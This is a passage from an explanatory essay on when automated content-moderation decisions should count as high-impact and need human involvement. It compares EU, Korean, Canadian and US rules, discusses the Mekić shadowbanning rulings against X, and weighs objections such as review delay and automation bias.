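*Vulnerability* is how hard it would be for someone to bear the loss. The knife seller is more vulnerable to a ban than a department store because she loses her only sales channel, while the store still has many others.

*Redress* is the chance that someone will correct a mistake, which is different from whether the mistake can be reversed. Meta could have restored most of the posts in 7amleh's cases within seconds, but nearly half of the group's appeals got no answer.

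The chance of a mistake isn't one of the criteria. An accuracy of 99 in 100 is a reason to trust software with more decisions, but it doesn't make a wrongful report to the police any less serious for the person reported.

The criteria also depend on the post. An hour's hold is usually mild and easy to lift, but it is far too long if the post is a woman's plea for help during an attack.

### Small decisions that add up

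Moderation is a hard case for any such test because it involves billions of decisions, most of which matter little. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it should rescue Jones at once, no matter how many millions are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

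On this view, if a platform wrongly shows ten million posts to slightly fewer people, no one who posted them has as serious a complaint as one man wrongly reported to the police. That seems right when each person suffers a single small loss, as Scanlon's viewers do when they miss 15 minutes. But moderation can impose small losses on the same people again and again.

Many of Meta's removals each add a *strike* to the user's account, and enough strikes within a year lead to restrictions and finally to a permanent ban. The Oversight Board found that a 30-day restriction on posting begins after five strikes according to one Meta page and after ten according to another. The invented user who posts daily in a dialect that the classifier misreads, and who wrongly loses a post about every three weeks, would have about 17 removals in a year. Not every removal brings a strike, but through decisions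 that each looked trivial, she could plausibly lose her account without breaking a rule.

Small losses to individual authors can also add up to a loss for the public. Suppose that in the week before a referendum, a platform shows every post from one side to 10% fewer people. Each author loses a few readers and probably never notices, but voters don't get a fair hearing of the question. No author could claim that public loss as her own.

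It therefore makes more sense to label the demotion setting "high-impact" than to label each demotion that way. A platform could let software make all ten million demotions and still require named people to test the setting, approve it and publish what they expected it to do. Most laws are instead based on either the single decision or the field in which a system works.

### How laws draw the line

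The European Union's AI Act identifies high-risk AI systems mainly through a list in *Annex III*, which names eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and the courts. The list does not include content moderation.

The list has some odd results. It includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so software that scores a moderator's performance could be high-risk even though the software that judges users' posts is not. It also includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it doesn't cover the filter that blocks someone's card at the till.

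A system in a listed area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a person's assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

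The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what human oversight involves for systems that do count as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override any output and halt the system "in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

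Most of Article 14 would suit moderation well, but the stop button would raise a problem because a moderation system, unlike a lift, has no obvious safe state to stop in. If a platform switches off its classifiers, the posts they would have removed stay up, and if it stops accepting posts instead, nobody can post. Someone would have to decide in advance, for each rule, which of these counts as the safe state.

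These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

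Platforms still face some supervision. Under the same regulation, oversight of AI built into very large platforms starts with the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act (DSA). The EU's AI Office can then investigate. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

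South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a list. It treats AI as high-impact if it may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. Operators must have people supervise such systems and must plan how to explain their results. Moderation isn't on the list, although the government can add fields by decree.

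When a law lists the systems it covers, a company can easily check before launch whether its own is included. The drawback is that the list sorts systems by field, so spam filters and permanent bans both fall under moderation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it or another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

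Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having someone click on every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a ban may still fall under Article 22 if the reviewer has 20 seconds and nearly always agrees with the software, although the court wasn't asked about moderation.

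Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This definition applies whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind private platforms.

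Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to the five criteria, but it applies only to government. It sorts decisions into four levels. Effects are reversible and brief at level I, likely to be reversible and short-term at level II, difficult to reverse and ongoing at level III, and irreversible at level IV. A machine may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

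Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left "high-impact" largely undefined. In November 2023, the responsible minister proposed amendments listing seven classes of high-impact system, including AI that moderates content on online platforms or controls how prominently it appears. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

The EU's list is too narrow, but the amendment would have been too broad, since it put deleting a fake sunglasses advertisement in the same class as closing someone's account. It did reflect the fact that ranking posts can matter as much as removing them.

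### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA regulates moderation directly, whether or not moderation as a whole counts as high-impact. Under Article 14, platforms must apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. Their terms must also explain how they use algorithms and human review.

Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts her post or account. It covers demotion as well as removal. The statement must disclose whether automated means played a part in finding the post or in deciding about it. (Platforms don't owe reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes, which spares them from writing to spammers.)

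Article 15 requires regular public reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which keeps good results in English from hiding poor ones in Maltese. They don't have to do this for other languages, such as Amharic, so poor results in those languages can stay hidden.

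Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain about a restriction. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which the platform may not make solely by automated means. If Article 20 had covered the appeal over the Al-Shifa video, Meta could not lawfully have decided it by a classifier's score alone.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets automated systems make the first decision about nearly anything, and requires human review when someone objects. This suits removals of ordinary posts. It works less well when the harm happens before the review, and it doesn't help people who don't know that a platform has restricted them.

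### What platforms report

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each record shows whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully, partially or not at all automated. Researchers can use the dates in each record to calculate how long the platform took.

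In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024) analysed 156 million statements from the first two months. They found that platforms detected and decided most cases automatically, but that X reported using only non-automated methods. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Differences in user behaviour can hardly explain a gap that large, which must partly reflect how much each company moderates, and perhaps what each thought it had to report.

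*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) compared 353 million records from eight large social media platforms with the companies' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X's data had the most inconsistencies. Some of the inconsistencies arose because the database's categories didn't always fit what the platforms do.

The dates give a rough idea of speed. Like Truong and colleagues' estimates of removal delays, they mostly measure how long a post existed before the platform acted, so a quick decision about an old post looks slow.

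Both studies of the database cover its first months, and reporting may have improved since. But even a perfect record of how far each decision was automated couldn't show whether the decision was right. A "partially automated" decision could come from a reviewer who studied a video for ten minutes or one who clicked without watching it.

### Danny Mekić's account

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, posted on X about criticism of the EU's plans to tackle child sexual abuse material. According to NL Times, the news item he shared included the term "child pornography". X then restricted his account without telling him, and he found out what had happened by going to court. According to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), X hid the account from search suggestions, a practice known as *shadowbanning*.

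Within days, Mekić asked X for his data. He found the answer inadequate and brought two cases. The Amsterdam District Court's judgment (2024) quotes a January 2024 letter in which X's representative conceded, after further investigation, that the post hadn't broken X's rules. X had lifted the restriction.

On 5 July 2024 the court ruled that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA by giving no proper reasons, and Article 12 by failing to offer users a suitable point of contact. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadowbanning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA.

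The damages came to $1.87, for the time Mekić went without the full service he had paid for. X had argued that the case was too important for the small claims procedure, because the ruling could affect other cases and so cost it far more. X had a point, since the practice could affect a great many users, even though the sum was trivial for one.

The day before, the same court had ordered X under the GDPR to explain the automated decision to Mekić, including the factors behind it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the order also covered X's "reputation scores" and a system called Guano, which tracks the moderation actions taken on an account. X would have to pay €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. X appealed, and in April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirmed that Mekić was entitled to his data.

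The GDPR order rests partly on Article 22, so the court evidently accepted that hiding a person's account from search can affect them significantly. Most people would consider this one of the mildest penalties. A court in Ghent also ruled against Meta over shadowbanning. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that Meta had failed to disclose the automated decision-making, its logic and its likely consequences.

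The case doesn't show that these laws work well for ordinary users. Mekić is a privacy expert, and it still took him two and a half years to reach the appeal ruling. X stated in its own filings that it made no automated moderation decisions during the weeks when it restricted him. A user who hadn't noticed the drop in attention, or had assumed it was normal variation, wouldn't have known there was anything to complain about.

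### Weapons

Many governments want to ban autonomous weapons outright. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. It would allow others but limit, for example, where and for how long they operate. In 2023 the Committee's president and the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

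Russia, the United States and some other states have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Opponents argue that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and American officials have added that more precise weapons could spare civilians. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

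In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts had a mandate to work out elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The mandate didn't commit anyone to a treaty, and because the group works by consensus, any one state can block a ban. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might then refuse to join.

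Killing a person is as high-impact as a decision can be by the five criteria, since it is irreversible and the victim can't appeal. The Red Cross proposal would still allow systems that shoot down missiles, because the time pressure is real and the intended target isn't a person. Such systems can still kill people, as the Patriot did twice in 2003 when it misidentified its targets as missiles.

Moderation mistakes rarely kill anyone, so the people affected can usually complain. Reviewing a decision afterwards can therefore help a social media user, though it could not help a pilot who had died. The less harm a later review could repair, the earlier in the process a person should be involved.

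### Five actions

The table applies this principle to five things a platform might do to a user, based on a plausible reading of three rules. Courts haven't settled most of these points. The last column is hypothetical because Canada's directive doesn't apply to platforms.

| Action | GDPR, Article 22 | DSA | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a post less | A machine may decide, unless the effect is significant | A machine may decide; staff supervise complaints | A machine may decide |
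| Holding a post until review | A machine may usually decide | A machine may decide; staff supervise complaints | A machine may decide |
| Removing a post | A machine may usually decide | A machine may decide; staff supervise complaints | A machine may decide, unless the loss is hard to reverse |
| Disabling an account for good | Often a person, at least on request | A machine may decide; staff supervise complaints | A person decides |
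| Reporting a user to the police | Probably a person | The platform must report suspected threats to life, and a machine may do it | A person decides |

The EU's AI Act and South Korea's Act would allow a machine to make all five decisions, because neither lists moderation as a high-risk or high-impact use. If the American memorandum applied to platforms, it would probably classify at least the last two as high-impact. Platforms would then have to test their systems, oversee them and offer appeals, but a machine could still make the decisions.

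Showing a post to fewer people is mild and easy to reverse, so a machine can do it. But the user may never find out, and so may never seek redress. Notifying the user would therefore do more good here than having a person review the decision. Holding a post for review is also mild if the hold ends quickly, but a platform should treat a hold that no reviewer ends as a removal.

The impact of removal varies more than that of other actions. A machine can delete spam, but removing the man's video of the shooting may cause a severe and permanent loss, much of it to other people. Here the type of post matters more than the type of action. A platform could let software remove most posts but send apparent footage of killings by soldiers or police to a person first, and hold the post or put a warning screen over it until that person decides.

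A permanent ban removes all of a user's posts at once, along with her contacts and often her income. Many people who commented on the Oversight Board's account case said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation, though they had never posted anything like it. Some said they had opened new accounts to pay for customer support, and that Meta then banned those too, for evading the first ban.

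Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, so a person reviews the case only after the account has been disabled. It would be better for software to suspend an account that looks dangerous, and for a person to decide within a few days whether to make the suspension permanent. The suspension could use the read-only mode that the Board mentioned, in which the user can see everything but cannot post.

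A report to the police is the hardest to undo, because the platform can't withdraw an investigation. It is also the only one of the five that users can't complain about under Article 20 of the DSA. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google didn't restore his account.

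A person should make this decision, as Meta says it intends. But according to the Times, a person had also looked at the father's pictures. The reviewer could see the photographs but not the doctor's request, so the company needed to ask the father before closing the account, unless asking would have put a child in danger.

### Delay and empty formality

One objection to these duties is that they slow protection. If a person must approve every ban, a scammer can keep cheating people until a reviewer is free. The DSA mostly avoids this delay because its human review comes after the platform has acted. Suspending an account quickly and then having a person decide on the ban also avoids it.

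The objection is stronger when the number of removals is very large. TikTok's US business removed over 14 million fake accounts in one quarter. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the company would need about 6,000 people working 30 hours a week, and they would spend nearly all that time confirming correct removals. Any sensible rule would exempt mass-produced fake accounts from human review. But then the software would decide who gets a human decision, and it may wrongly classify a real person with an unusual way of posting as fake. Letting her prove her identity on appeal would help, but she would have to give up some privacy.

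A less obvious objection is that the duties become a formality. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker called Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is watching. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to address this by naming automation bias. But it requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, and awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between the companies that build a system and those that use it.

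Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee a sound decision either, since Meta's two-person rule didn't keep the Colombian cartoon out of its image bank. The DSA bans platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, but a platform could arguably comply by having someone approve the software's answers in batches of fifty. The DSA also requires qualified supervision, which gives a regulator some grounds to object.

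Regulators could use statistics to detect when a review is only a formality. The DSA already requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. If independent auditors who couldn't see the original verdicts found that one in 20 contested removals was wrong, while the platform's complaints staff reversed only one in 1,000, regulators could conclude that the staff weren't really reviewing the decisions.
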